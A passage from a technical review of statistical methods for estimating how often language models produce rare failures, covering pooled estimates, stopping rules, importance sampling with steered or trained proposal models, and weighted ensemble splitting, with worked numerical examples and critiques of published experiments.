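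The combined intervals were about 20% narrower than the direct ones. Their average coverage was at least 90% on most datasets, compared with the nominal 95%. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the method guarantees coverage only on average across topics. They also advise against minimising average error when only some groups matter, as is usual when an evaluator is looking for dangerous prompts.

### Prediction-powered smoothing

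Kawano and colleagues take this approach further with a method they call prediction-powered smoothing, which uses predictions twice. It first adjusts each group's direct estimate, using the weighted version of prediction-powered inference mentioned earlier:

adjusted estimate = sample average + λ × (average prediction for all items − average prediction for sampled items).

If the sample happens to contain unusually easy questions, their predictions are higher than the group's average, and the adjustment lowers the estimate. A regression sets λ, which stays near zero if the predictions are useless. The adjusted estimates then go into a Fay-Herriot model, which shrinks them towards a value based on each group's average prediction. An extended version also shares information between related groups, such as task types from the same benchmark.

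The researchers tested the method on data that contain every outcome, so they knew the true averages. One dataset records whether Microsoft's phi-4 model correctly answered each of 9,324 questions in 34 task types. The predictions came from the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly. The researchers drew 100 random samples at each label budget. A 10% budget gave about 27 questions per task type.

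| Method | Typical error at 10% / 20% / 30% of labels (percentage points) | Coverage of 95% intervals at the same budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 93.5% / 94.1% / 95.2% |
| Pooling without predictions | 8.0 / 5.5 / 4.1 | 94.1% / 93.7% / 95.1% |
| Adjusted direct estimate | 7.4 / 5.0 / 3.6 | 94.2% / 94.2% / 95.3% |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 6.1 / 4.5 / 3.4 | 94.4% / 94.5% / 95.5% |
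| Smoothing with related groups | 5.9 / 4.4 / 3.3 | 94.2% / 94.3% / 95.4% |

The last method's error was 27% smaller than the direct estimate's at the lowest budget and 18% smaller at the highest. The benefit depends on good predictions. When the researchers used the answers of a single specialist mathematics model instead, the extended method's error at the lowest budget was 7.2 points.

The other dataset contains 68,371 chatbot answers that users rated from 1 to 100. The researchers divided them into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. With 10% of the ratings, the best method had a typical error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the direct estimates. In the quarter of groups with the least precise direct estimates, its intervals were about 7 points wide instead of 15. Coverage was between 94% and 96% for every method.

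These results are good evidence that pooling can estimate moderate averages over groups, but they leave out the case that matters most for rare failures, in which no sampled answer fails. In the phi-4 test, the researchers dropped a task type from the scores whenever its sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, because the estimated variance was then zero. This affected only 0.6 of the 34 types on average at the lowest budget. They also excluded one task type on which phi-4 answered every question correctly. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with 20 answers each, the same rule would exclude the 868 prompts with no observed failures.

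### Choosing a method without knowing the true values

An evaluator who has only a small sample can't calculate these errors directly, so Kawano and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation. The evaluator splits the labelled items into five parts, fits each method to four of them and compares its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. Because those direct estimates are noisy, a simple comparison makes every method look worse than it is. Their score subtracts an estimate of the noise and corrects for all five parts coming from the same sample.

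In tests on the chatbot ratings, the score was no better than simpler procedures at picking a method, but it was much better at estimating the chosen method's error. Its estimate was 1.07 times the true error, compared with 4 times for uncorrected cross-validation and 2.6 times when the researchers set aside half the labels for checking.

This correction would not help with prompts that show no failures. If all 20 answers are clean, every part contains only zeros, so the estimated noise is zero. The prompt's score is then the squared distance between its estimate and zero, so a raw rate of 0% gets a perfect score even if the prompt is dangerous.

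### Choosing the next prompt and deciding when to stop

Kher and colleagues choose which prompts to sample in order to estimate how many meet a threshold, such as a refusal rate above 95%. After each answer, their method updates that prompt's own beta distribution and calculates which prompt's next answer should most reduce the uncertainty in that count. A prompt that is almost certainly above or below the threshold gets few further answers.

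The method needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than equal sampling on two tests of AI agents, and over 50% fewer on a test that compared two chatbots. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, it needed no fewer answers at a threshold of 95%, but 54% to 84% fewer at thresholds of 80% or lower.

The difference arises because high thresholds take many answers to confirm. With a uniform prior, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before the evaluator can be 95% sure that its refusal rate is above 95%, and about 3,000 for a threshold of 99.9%. If most prompts are near the top of the scale, nearly all of them need this many answers, so moving answers between them saves little.

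*Knowing When to Stop*, from the UK AI Security Institute, instead sets a rule for ending the test. By default, sampling stops when the 97% credible interval is less than 5 percentage points wide, or when further answers have almost stopped narrowing it. The rule applies both to single prompts and to groups of prompts. In nine tests, each with about 200 items and ten answers per item, the researcher ran the full evaluation and noted where the rule would have stopped it. The rule would have cut the number of answers by 57% to 97%. The average score changed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest change was 0.022.

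An error of 0.006 is small for an average score of 0.5, but it is six times a failure probability of 0.001. As a safeguard for rates below 1%, the method multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. The nine tests did not trigger this safeguard, since the lowest score was about 5%, and the paper examines it separately. Even with the safeguard, the default limit allows an interval almost one percentage point wide. An evaluator who wants to distinguish a failure probability of 0.001 from zero would have to set a much stricter limit, which would remove most of the savings.

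### Checking the estimates prompt by prompt

A forecast for a whole set of prompts can be right even when the estimates for single prompts are badly wrong. In the earlier beta-binomial example, the model gives each of the 868 prompts with no failures the same 7.9% chance of failing at least once in 20 further answers, which implies that about 68 of them would fail. That total could be exactly right even if the true chances differ widely between prompts.

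Averages can hide extreme prompts in real tests too. On JailbreakBench, Kher and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini refused most of the harmful requests more than 95% of the time, but they calculated a 90% probability that it refused at least one request less than 2% of the time.

A test of prompt-level estimates would need a large bank of answers and could work as follows:

1. Sample 10,000 answers to each prompt and label them all with the same judge.
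2. Draw 20 answers per prompt at random, fit the pooled model to them, and record an estimate and a 95% interval for every prompt.
3. Calculate each prompt's reference value from the answers that were not in the draw.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit many times.
5. Group the prompts by reference value, and calculate for each group how often the intervals contain it.

The last step matters most because low-risk prompts usually far outnumber high-risk ones and dominate any overall figure. The beta-binomial example shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the coverage of intervals computed from 20 answers when the fitted distribution is exactly right, with the Clopper-Pearson interval for comparison.

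| True failure probability | Pooled 95% interval | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | 98% |
| 20% | 59% | 98% |

For the riskier prompts in the last two rows, pooled intervals that miss the true value almost always lie below it. Real failure probabilities won't follow a beta distribution exactly, so coverage could be even lower.

Low coverage for high-risk prompts therefore doesn't prove that the fitted distribution is wrong. To test the distribution, the evaluator can group the prompts by their results in the small draw. In the example, the interval after 20 clean answers ends at 3.8%. If the fitted distribution is right, about 2.5% of the clean prompts, or 22 of the 868, should have reference values above that. If the bank contains 100 such prompts, the distribution badly underestimates how many dangerous prompts look clean.

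The reference values also contain errors, which are large for the rarest failures even with 10,000 answers, so some prompts would be in the wrong risk group by chance. The evaluator can reduce this bias by using half of the bank to group the prompts and the other half to calculate the reference values. For prompts with no failures in the whole bank, the test can show that an interval is too high but not that it is too low.

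Angell and colleagues have already collected a bank of 10,000 answers per prompt, which is close to what the test needs. The SABER researchers drew small samples from a bank with as many answers per prompt, but they scored only the average over requests. Repeating the draws would give a precise coverage figure for each prompt in such a bank, but it wouldn't add any prompts. If only five prompts in the bank fail more than 10% of the time, the result for that group may not hold for other prompts that fail that often.

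## Sampling from a model that fails more often: importance sampling

Pooling can't separate dangerous prompts from similar safe ones when none of them has failed yet, and at a failure probability of 0.0001 the first failure takes about 10,000 answers on average. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed to estimate the failure probability of a target model. It draws the answers from a proposal model that fails much more often, then weights each answer to correct for the change of model.

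### The estimate and its weights

Let P(x) be the probability that the target model gives the answer x to the prompt, and let Q(x) be the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x a failure and 0 if not. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

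The sum on the right is an average over answers from the proposal model. The ratio w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. The evaluator draws n answers from the proposal and calculates

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(x_i) h(x_i).

If the proposal is 1,000 times as likely as the target to give a particular failing answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The resulting estimate is unbiased, like the raw rate.

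The identity holds only if Q(x) is above zero for every failing answer that the target can give, which is called the support condition. If the proposal cannot give some of these answers, the estimate is too low on average, however many samples the evaluator draws. Top-p sampling in the proposal can break the condition by ruling out unlikely tokens. The evaluator must also calculate P(x) at the target's temperature and cut-off. If the target uses top-p sampling, many of the proposal's answers may contain a token that the target would discard, which gives those answers a weight of zero.

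The ideal proposal gives only failing answers, in the same proportions as the target does:

Q(x) = P(x)h(x)/p.

Every weight is then equal to p, and a single sample gives the exact answer. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) call this the zero-variance distribution in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. Its formula contains the unknown p, so nobody can simply write it down, but it shows that a good proposal should fail often and have the same mix of failures as the target.

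The typical error depends on W, the average weight of the failing answers when the target writes them:

relative standard error = √((W/p − 1)/n).

With direct sampling, every weight is 1 and this becomes the formula for the raw rate. With the ideal proposal, W equals p and the error is zero.

### A good proposal and a misleading one

Suppose p is 0.0001 and the proposal fails on 20% of its answers, with equal weights on all the failures. Each weight is 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 answers will be failures, and the relative error is √(4/500), or about 9%. Direct sampling would have a 95% chance of finding no failures in 500 answers, and would need about 1.25 million answers to reach the same accuracy.

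Now suppose the target can fail in two ways, A and B, each with probability 0.00005. The proposal produces A in 20% of its answers but B in only one in 100,000.

| | Probability under the target | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |
| Form B | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 5 |

A run of 500 answers can then go in two ways:

| | No answer of form B | One answer of form B |
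|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Typical estimate | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Compared with the true value | Half | 100 times too high |
| Estimated relative error | 9% | About 100% |

The estimates still average 0.0001, as the identity implies, but almost no run gives a value near that. A typical run gives a 95% interval from about 0.00004 to 0.00006, which excludes the true value. Repeating the run doesn't help much, because there is a 95% chance that ten runs of 500 answers would all miss form B and agree closely with one another.

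The true relative error with this proposal, over all possible runs, is about 700%, compared with about 450% for 500 direct samples. By this measure, the proposal is worse than sampling directly from the target, even though it fails 2,000 times as often as the target.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing happens in a simple case. A standard normal variable counts as a failure if it is above γ or below −kγ, and the samples come from a proposal centred on γ. The estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, with a small estimated error. The missed region can be the more likely one. With cut-offs of 4 and −3, for example, the estimate would be about 0.00003 when the true probability is about 0.0014.

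Missing a form of failure does little harm if that form contributes a negligible share of p. But *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives an example in which a moderately sized sample misses a non-negligible region, and notes that evaluators still need ways to judge whether an estimate is reliable.

### Using several proposals

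An evaluator who knows about form B can fix this by adding a proposal that produces it. Suppose half of the 500 answers come from a second proposal that gives form B 20% of the time, and the evaluator calculates Q(x) for the mixture of the two proposals. Each form then has a probability of about 0.1 under the mixture and a weight of 0.0005, and the error returns to 9%.

*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) tests this remedy on a problem with an exact answer. A program draws letters at random from an alphabet of four, and the rare event is that any one of the four makes up at least half of the sample. A sampler that favoured one letter gave estimates that settled at a quarter of the true probability, with small reported errors. A mixture of four samplers, one for each letter, stayed within 2% of the exact value at every sample size in the test.

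A mixture can also include the target, which Hesterberg (1995) showed limits the weights in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If a share α of the answers comes from the target, Q(x) is at least αP(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. In the two-form example, taking half the answers from the target lowers the weight of form B from 5 to about 1.7. An unlucky run then distorts the estimate less, but 98.5% of runs still contain no answer of form B. Including the target does little to find failures that nobody knew about.

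Arief and colleagues give an upper bound on the failure probability, with a guarantee. They train a classifier to enclose every failure in a region, then estimate the probability of that region. The guarantee assumes that any case more extreme than a failing one also fails. This is plausible for some tests of self-driving cars, but the possible answers to a prompt have no obvious order of this kind.

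### Effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce the information in a sample. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_e = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which equals n if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives an example from project planning. A project has ten tasks of random length, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Making all ten tasks four times as long on average produced plenty of overruns, but the 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them had 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 simulations this gave an estimate of 0.000032 with a relative error of about 1%.

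That successful run had an effective sample size of only 7,470, less than 4% of the number of simulations, although its variance was about 1,200 times smaller than direct sampling would have given. When calculated from all the weights, effective sample size measures how well the sample represents the target's ordinary behaviour. Direct sampling gets a perfect score even if it produces no failures, because all its weights are 1.

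For a failure probability it is more useful to apply the formula to the failing answers alone. The estimated relative error is then exactly

√(1/n_e − 1/n).

In the example with equal weights, 100 failures among 500 answers give n_e = 100 and an error of 9%. The usual run in the two-form example gives the same figures. So a low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one doesn't show that the proposal has covered every form of failure.

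### Why long answers are difficult

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product too:

w(x) = [P(x_1)/Q(x_1)] × [P(x_2 | x_1)/Q(x_2 | x_1)] × … ,

with one ratio for each token. As Yang and colleagues point out, small differences at each step can add up to very uneven weights. If every ratio is 1.02, the weight after 300 tokens is about 380. If every ratio is 0.98, it is about 0.002.

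Real ratios go up and down, so some of the differences cancel, but the spread of the weights still grows with length. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means that the two models typically differ by about 10% on a token. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √T after T tokens, and if it is normally distributed, the weights have these effects:

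| Length of the failing answers | Standard deviation of the log weight | Failing answers needed to match 100 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1 | 270 |
| 400 tokens | 2 | 5,500 |
| 900 tokens | 3 | 810,000 |

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly finds that, for the weights used in training language models, the variance of the whole-answer ratio grows exponentially with length. Developers often avoid this in training by using the ratio for one token at a time, or by scaling down the whole-answer ratio according to length. Both shortcuts introduce bias, which may be acceptable in training, but an evaluator who used them would no longer be estimating p.

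### How many samples a proposal needs

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) relates the number of samples needed to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For rare events, the relevant divergence D is between the target's distribution over failing answers and the proposal. It equals the average of ln(w(x)/p) over failing answers from the target, where w(x) is the target's probability of answer x divided by the proposal's, and p is the target's failure probability. If ln(w(x)/p) doesn't vary much around its average, an accurate estimate takes about e^D samples, and an estimate from far fewer will usually be inaccurate.

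With direct sampling, w is 1, so e^D is 1/p, which is 10,000 in the example. With the good proposal, w/p is 5 for every failure, so about five samples give the right order of magnitude and a few hundred give a precise estimate.

In the two-form example, w/p is 2.5 for form A and 50,000 for form B. The logarithms of these values lie far from their average, so the rule based on e^D doesn't apply. That average gives e^D = 354, which wrongly suggests that 500 samples are nearly enough. Beh and colleagues give a condition that covers such cases. As failures become rarer, the estimate converges if and only if w/p becomes small compared with n for practically all of the target's failures. Half of the failures here have a w/p of 50,000, so n must be well above 50,000.

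Beh and colleagues also prove that the proposal must produce many failures for the estimate to converge, but that this is not enough. They conjecture that, in a standard test problem, the best normally distributed proposal gets close to the right answer with far fewer samples than direct sampling needs, but its weights have such heavy tails that direct sampling may improve faster once both have enough samples.

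Other sample-size rules use the ordinary average of w/p, which equals one plus another measure, the chi-squared divergence. In the two-form example this average is about 25,000, a much better warning than 354. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes the average's close connection with the effective sample size. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives minimum sample sizes from both divergences.

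An evaluator can't rely on the proposal's own answers to estimate either divergence, because any form of failure missing from those answers is also missing from the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a small estimated variance is not a valid test of convergence, and they expect similar problems with any test that is itself an importance-sampling estimate. They suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total. This often works better, but they give an example in which it fails because one rarely sampled point has half the probability. In the usual run of the two-form example, the largest weight is only 1% of the total for failing answers, so this check would not reveal the problem.

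A few failures sampled directly from the target are more informative, because the evaluator can calculate how likely the proposal was to generate each one. If one of these failures has a w/p of 50,000, a run of 500 weighted samples is far too small. But this check requires direct failures, which are scarce when p is small.

### Steered proposals for language models

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by activation steering, which shifts the target model's internal activations during generation to make the unwanted behaviour more common. Stronger steering produces more failures but also moves the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights less even.

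Steering can change other behaviour as well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours on three open models and found that side effects were widespread. Even a change in tone or format that has nothing to do with safety matters for importance sampling, because every altered token probability affects the weight. Steering could also make the proposal less likely to sample some kinds of failure. For example, the target may sometimes begin with a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway, but a proposal steered away from refusing may rarely begin that way.

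Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the target. Mixing sets each token's probability to a weighted average of the steered model's and the target's. In switching, the steered model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. The ratio for every later token is 1, so only those first tokens affect the weight. Switching suits failures that depend on whether the model starts to comply.

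Mixing the two models token by token limits the importance weight much less tightly than Hesterberg's mixture of whole answers. If each token is drawn from the target model with 90% probability and from the steered model otherwise, each token's ratio is at most 1/0.9, but the limit on the product of the ratios after 100 tokens is about 38,000. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, with a 90% chance of choosing the target, would limit the weight to about 1.1 at any length, but only a tenth of the answers would come from the steered model.

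The proposal has three main settings, which are the strength of the steering, the share of mixing and the point of switching. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest divergence D from the ideal one. They generate answers under randomly chosen settings and then score each combination φ of settings by

−(1/k) × Σ w(x_i) h(x_i) ln Q_φ(x_i),

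where k is the number of answers. The best combination has the lowest score, which means that it gives high probability to the failing answers with large weights. The same answers can score every combination, so the search doesn't need new samples each time.

Only failing answers affect the score, so a form of failure that none of the trial proposals produces has no influence on which proposal is chosen. Owen gives an example in which the rare event is that the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds 6, so there are two equally likely forms of failure. A cross-entropy search moved towards one variable, ignored the other and gave about half the true probability. Yang and colleagues raise the related objection that steering and tuning both require examples of the failure, which may be hard to find if it is very rare. The next section covers their alternative.

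Angell and colleagues tune the settings on 10% of the prompts and use a single proposal for every prompt. This avoids a separate search for each prompt, but a proposal that suits most prompts may be poor for a prompt on which the model fails in an unusual way.

### Tests against 10,000 direct samples

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 weighted samples per prompt for each of the five models in their large sampling experiment and compared the estimates with the raw rates from 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates were close to these raw rates. At equal sample sizes, the weighted estimates also approached the raw rates faster than direct estimates did.

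In a further test with 500 weighted samples, the chosen proposal had a lower mean squared error on every model than proposals with other steering strengths. Using 500 weighted samples also gave a non-zero estimate for many more prompts than using 1,000 direct samples. But a single flagged answer from the proposal makes the estimate positive, however small its weight, so this second result doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

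Angell and colleagues then tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), both of which can occur with harmless prompts. They used 20 leading prompts for each behaviour, such as a question about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus", an animal that doesn't exist. GPT-OSS-120B, a large model from OpenAI, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. The coherence score matters because strong steering can make a model write nonsense.

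The weighted estimates were at least as accurate as direct ones at every sample size on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour. These results suggest the method works for more than refusals. However, the test used only 20 prompts per behaviour, and the researchers chose prompts that caused the behaviour often enough for direct sampling to measure it.

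### How much the method saves

Angell and colleagues describe a saving of 10 to 20 times in samples at roughly equal accuracy, which is 10,000 divided by 1,000 or by 500. At p = 0.0001, an importance-sampling estimate that only matches the accuracy of 10,000 direct samples still has an error as large as p itself. The ideal conditions in the worked example would give a saving of 2,500 times, so the reported figure is consistent with very uneven weights. The paper does not report effective sample sizes, which would help to show how uneven the weights were.

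Importance sampling reduces computing time less than it reduces the number of samples, because the evaluator needs the probability of every answer under both models, and mixing the models requires running both at every token. But the judge has 10 to 20 times fewer answers to label, which may matter more if people do the labelling.

The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest failures. One flagged answer in 10,000 gives a reference value of 0.0001, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. A weighted estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still fall within that interval.

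Angell and colleagues also left out every prompt whose reference value was zero, which leaves about 85 of the 313 prompts for Phi-4 and about 56 for Olmo-3-7B. The omission could hide estimates that are far too high. For example, 10,000 direct samples without a flag would be strong evidence against a weighted estimate of 0.001, but the comparison doesn't include such prompts.

Leaving out prompts with no flagged answers can also make good estimates look bad. Among prompts with a true failure probability of 0.00001, about one in ten will have a flagged answer in 10,000 samples, and only these enter the comparison. Their reference values are at least 0.0001, ten times the true probability, so a correct weighted estimate would look much too low.

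A fairer test would group the prompts by their weighted estimates, including prompts with no direct flags. For example, if 100 prompts have weighted estimates near 0.0001 and those estimates are right, 10,000 direct samples from each prompt should produce about 100 flags in total, give or take 10. This would test the estimates as a group far more precisely than testing any one prompt, although overestimates for some prompts could still offset underestimates for others.

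The plots also replace every estimate below one in a million with one in a million. A direct estimate of zero therefore counts as a hundredfold error when the reference value is one in 10,000, so direct sampling's average error depends partly on this cutoff.

The comparison is most convincing for failure probabilities of about 0.001 and above, where 10,000 direct samples give ten or more flags on average. It only weakly supports the estimates near 0.0001, and it cannot check estimates in the billionths or trillionths. An extremely low estimate needs particular caution, because the proposal may have found only failures that the target almost never produces and missed the more likely ones. If 10,000 direct samples for the prompt also produced no flags, the 95% upper bound from counting is still 0.0003, whatever the weighted estimate is.

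### Access to the model

Steering requires access to the model's internal workings, and computing the importance weights requires exact token probabilities under the target model. Developers can use the method on their own models, and anyone can use it on open models, but outside evaluators can't use it on a hosted model if they can only send prompts and read the answers. Angell and colleagues suggest that future proposal distributions might need only token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer, but many hosts don't offer these either.

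The tests covered fairly small models that answered a single prompt without reasoning first. The formula also works for a model that reasons before it answers, but the weight then includes the ratio for every reasoning token, even if the judge reads only the final answer. In a conversation with several turns, the ratios multiply across all of the model's turns, and the evaluator also has to simulate the user. In both cases, switching back to the target model after a few tokens would keep the weights from becoming extreme but do little to produce failures that develop late.

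### The estimate depends on the judge

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the two models but not for mistakes in the labels. With enough samples, the estimate approaches the probability that the judge flags an answer from the target model, whether or not the flag is correct.

In a small sample, the effect of a judge error depends on the answer's weight, unlike in direct sampling. Suppose the target refuses almost every time and the proposal refuses 10% of the time. Refusals then have an average weight of about 10. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers, the error adds about 10/500, or 0.02, to the estimate, 200 times the failure probability in the worked example. A false flag on an answer that only the proposal is likely to produce adds almost nothing.

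If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 50,000, however, the 50 or so refusals in a run will almost never include a false flag, while the same judge would add 0.00002 on average to the raw rate from direct sampling. The weighted estimate would then usually be lower than the raw rate, and possibly closer to the true failure probability, because the proposal rarely produces the answers that the judge gets wrong. A gap between the two estimates can therefore come from a missed form of failure or from false flags, and the only way to tell which is to read the answers. With 500 weighted samples, there may be only about 100 flagged answers to read, and the few with the largest weights affect the estimate most.

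## Reaching rarer failures: trained proposals, splitting and guided search

Angell and colleagues needed some failures to tune their steered models, and more failures, from 10,000 direct samples per prompt, to check the results. When the failure probability is below about one in 100,000, an evaluator may have no failures for either purpose. Directly sampling a reference estimate with a relative error of 10% then takes at least ten million answers, and about 100 billion if the probability is one in a billion.

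Older simulation methods often get round this with a score that measures how close an outcome came to failing. To estimate the probability that a queue reaches 1,000 people, an engineer can collect runs in which it reaches 100, restart from those, count how many reach 200, and so on. This is called multilevel splitting, and it estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional ones, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains. For example, six stages that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million.

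Many failures of language models have no such score. For example, an agent either deletes a customer's data or doesn't, and the runs without a deletion look much alike. The ideal score for a partial answer would be the chance that it ends in a failure. But Yang and colleagues point out that for an empty answer this chance is the failure probability itself, so calculating the score exactly would mean solving the original problem. Methods for rarer failures therefore use a guide that is easier to compute, and their accuracy depends heavily on the quality of that guide.

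### Training a proposal without any failures

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, uses a copy of the target model as its proposal model and trains that copy to make the event of interest more common. The training uses a smooth stand-in for the event. For example, if the event is that a certain token appears somewhere in the answer, the stand-in is the log of the probability that the proposal gives to that token, averaged over all positions. Every answer has such a value, whether or not the token appears, so training doesn't need examples of the event itself.

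Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw 128 answers from the current proposal.
2. For each answer x, calculate the stand-in S(x) and a penalty R(x). The penalty adds up, over all positions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the proposal's and the target's next-token probabilities.
3. Change the proposal's parameters slightly to raise the average of S(x) − λR(x).
4. Adjust λ, which controls how strongly the penalty holds the proposal near the target.

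The last step uses the effective sample size. If r is the effective sample size as a share of the answers, and ρ is the desired share, the new value is

λ × exp(η(ρ − r)),

where η is a small step size. When r falls below ρ, λ rises. Until a tenth of the answers show the event, r covers all the weights and ρ is only 0.5%. After that, r covers only the answers that show the event, and ρ is 10%.

When the fixed penalty λ was too small, the proposal concentrated on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates were far too low. Many batches contained no event when λ was too large.

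After 300 rounds, the researchers freeze the proposal, draw fresh answers and weight them exactly. The estimate is then unbiased even if the stand-in matches the event poorly, but a poor match can make it very inaccurate. A stand-in that is too broad mostly wastes samples. For example, an evaluator might want the probability that an agent obtains extra permissions and then deletes data, but train the proposal simply to issue delete commands. Many of its runs would lack the permissions and count as zero. A stand-in that is too narrow does more harm, because the proposal may rarely produce some forms of the failure, and the penalty cannot restore them. In a preliminary test with one trained proposal, errors grew in both directions as the event moved away from the stand-in.

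### Events with known probabilities

To check estimates as low as one in a billion, Yang and colleagues chose artificial events whose probabilities they could find by other means. They used 319 events on GPT-2 Small (OpenAI, 2019, about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (Google, about 2.6 billion parameters).

In the largest family, the event is that a chosen token appears in an answer of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The first appearance can happen at only one position, so the probability of the event is the average, over ordinary answers, of

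Σ P(token at position t | text so far), adding only positions before the token has appeared.

Every answer contributes to this average, even if the token never appears in it. For the rarest token in GPT-2's 50-token answers, about a million answers gave an estimated probability of 0.000000004, with a relative error of 0.74%. Counting the token's appearances in the same answers would almost certainly have given zero.

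The second family requires three tokens to appear, either in a set order or in any order. The same calculation works, but only answers that already contain two of the tokens contribute, so the reference values for the rarest events have errors of 7% to 9%. In the third family, a simple classifier adds up the tokens' profanity scores, and the event occurs when the total passes a threshold. The researchers had to count these events directly.

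Only the single-token events have probabilities as low as one in a billion. The rarest three-token event has a probability of about one in 800,000, and the rarest profanity event about one in 16,000.

### Measuring error on a log scale

The usual measure of accuracy, the average squared relative error, works badly for very rare events. An estimate that is too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, whereas one that is 100 times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801. If such overestimates happen once in 10,000 runs, a test with a hundred runs will probably miss them, and the method will look much more accurate than it is.

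A useless method can score well on this measure. A program that always returns zero has a squared relative error of 1. For a one-in-a-billion event, direct sampling with 128 answers has an expected squared relative error of about eight million, because on the rare occasions when the event appears in the sample, the estimate is far too high. Yang and colleagues saw a milder case, in which the token with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement over direct sampling.

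They instead use the absolute value of log₁₀(estimate/true value), which is 1 for an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. They summarize repeated runs by the 95th percentile of this error, so a value of 1 means 95% of runs came within a factor of ten. Direct sampling meets that standard with about 3/p answers, which by the rule of three give a 95% chance of at least one event.

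This measure ignores the worst 5% of runs, and a factor of ten is a loose standard. The misleading proposal described earlier missed one of two equally likely forms of failure in 99.5% of runs. It would score 0.3, because its estimate in those runs is half the true value, which is well within a factor of ten.

### How much the training saves

For 60 single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. Each estimate used 128 answers, not counting the 38,400 that the researchers used to train each proposal.

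The saving of more than 800 times takes training into account. It applies to single tokens on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, averaged over ten tokens at each answer length, and it holds at every plotted level of accuracy. The table shows the smaller savings for other events, all in 10-token answers from GPT-2 Small. Its accuracy standard is that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten.

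| Event | Probability | Direct answers needed | Proposal answers needed | Saving in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token (average of ten) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in any order | 1 in 150 | 455 | 256 | None (about 146 times slower) |

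At the speeds the researchers measured, direct sampling would take four and a half days for the first row, while the method would take less than four minutes, nearly all of it training. For the rarest profanity event on GPT-2's 10-token answers, the method needed 64 answers and direct sampling needed about 35,000. But if training takes as long as it does for single tokens, direct sampling would still finish slightly sooner.

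Errors were also larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 at the same answer length. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because Gemma's vocabulary is five times as large.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Splitting avoids training a proposal, because every token comes from the target model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists have used since the 1990s to simulate rare events such as proteins binding to each other. The evaluator starts with N empty answers, each with weight 1/N, and repeats these steps:

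1. Extend every partial answer by a few tokens, drawn from the target model.
2. Group partial answers that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
3. Give each group a number of places, for example the same number for every group. Fill the places by drawing members of the group at random, with probability proportional to their weights. Some partial answers are then copied, and others dropped.
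4. Divide the group's total weight equally among its places.

When the answers are complete, the estimate is the total weight of those that failed.

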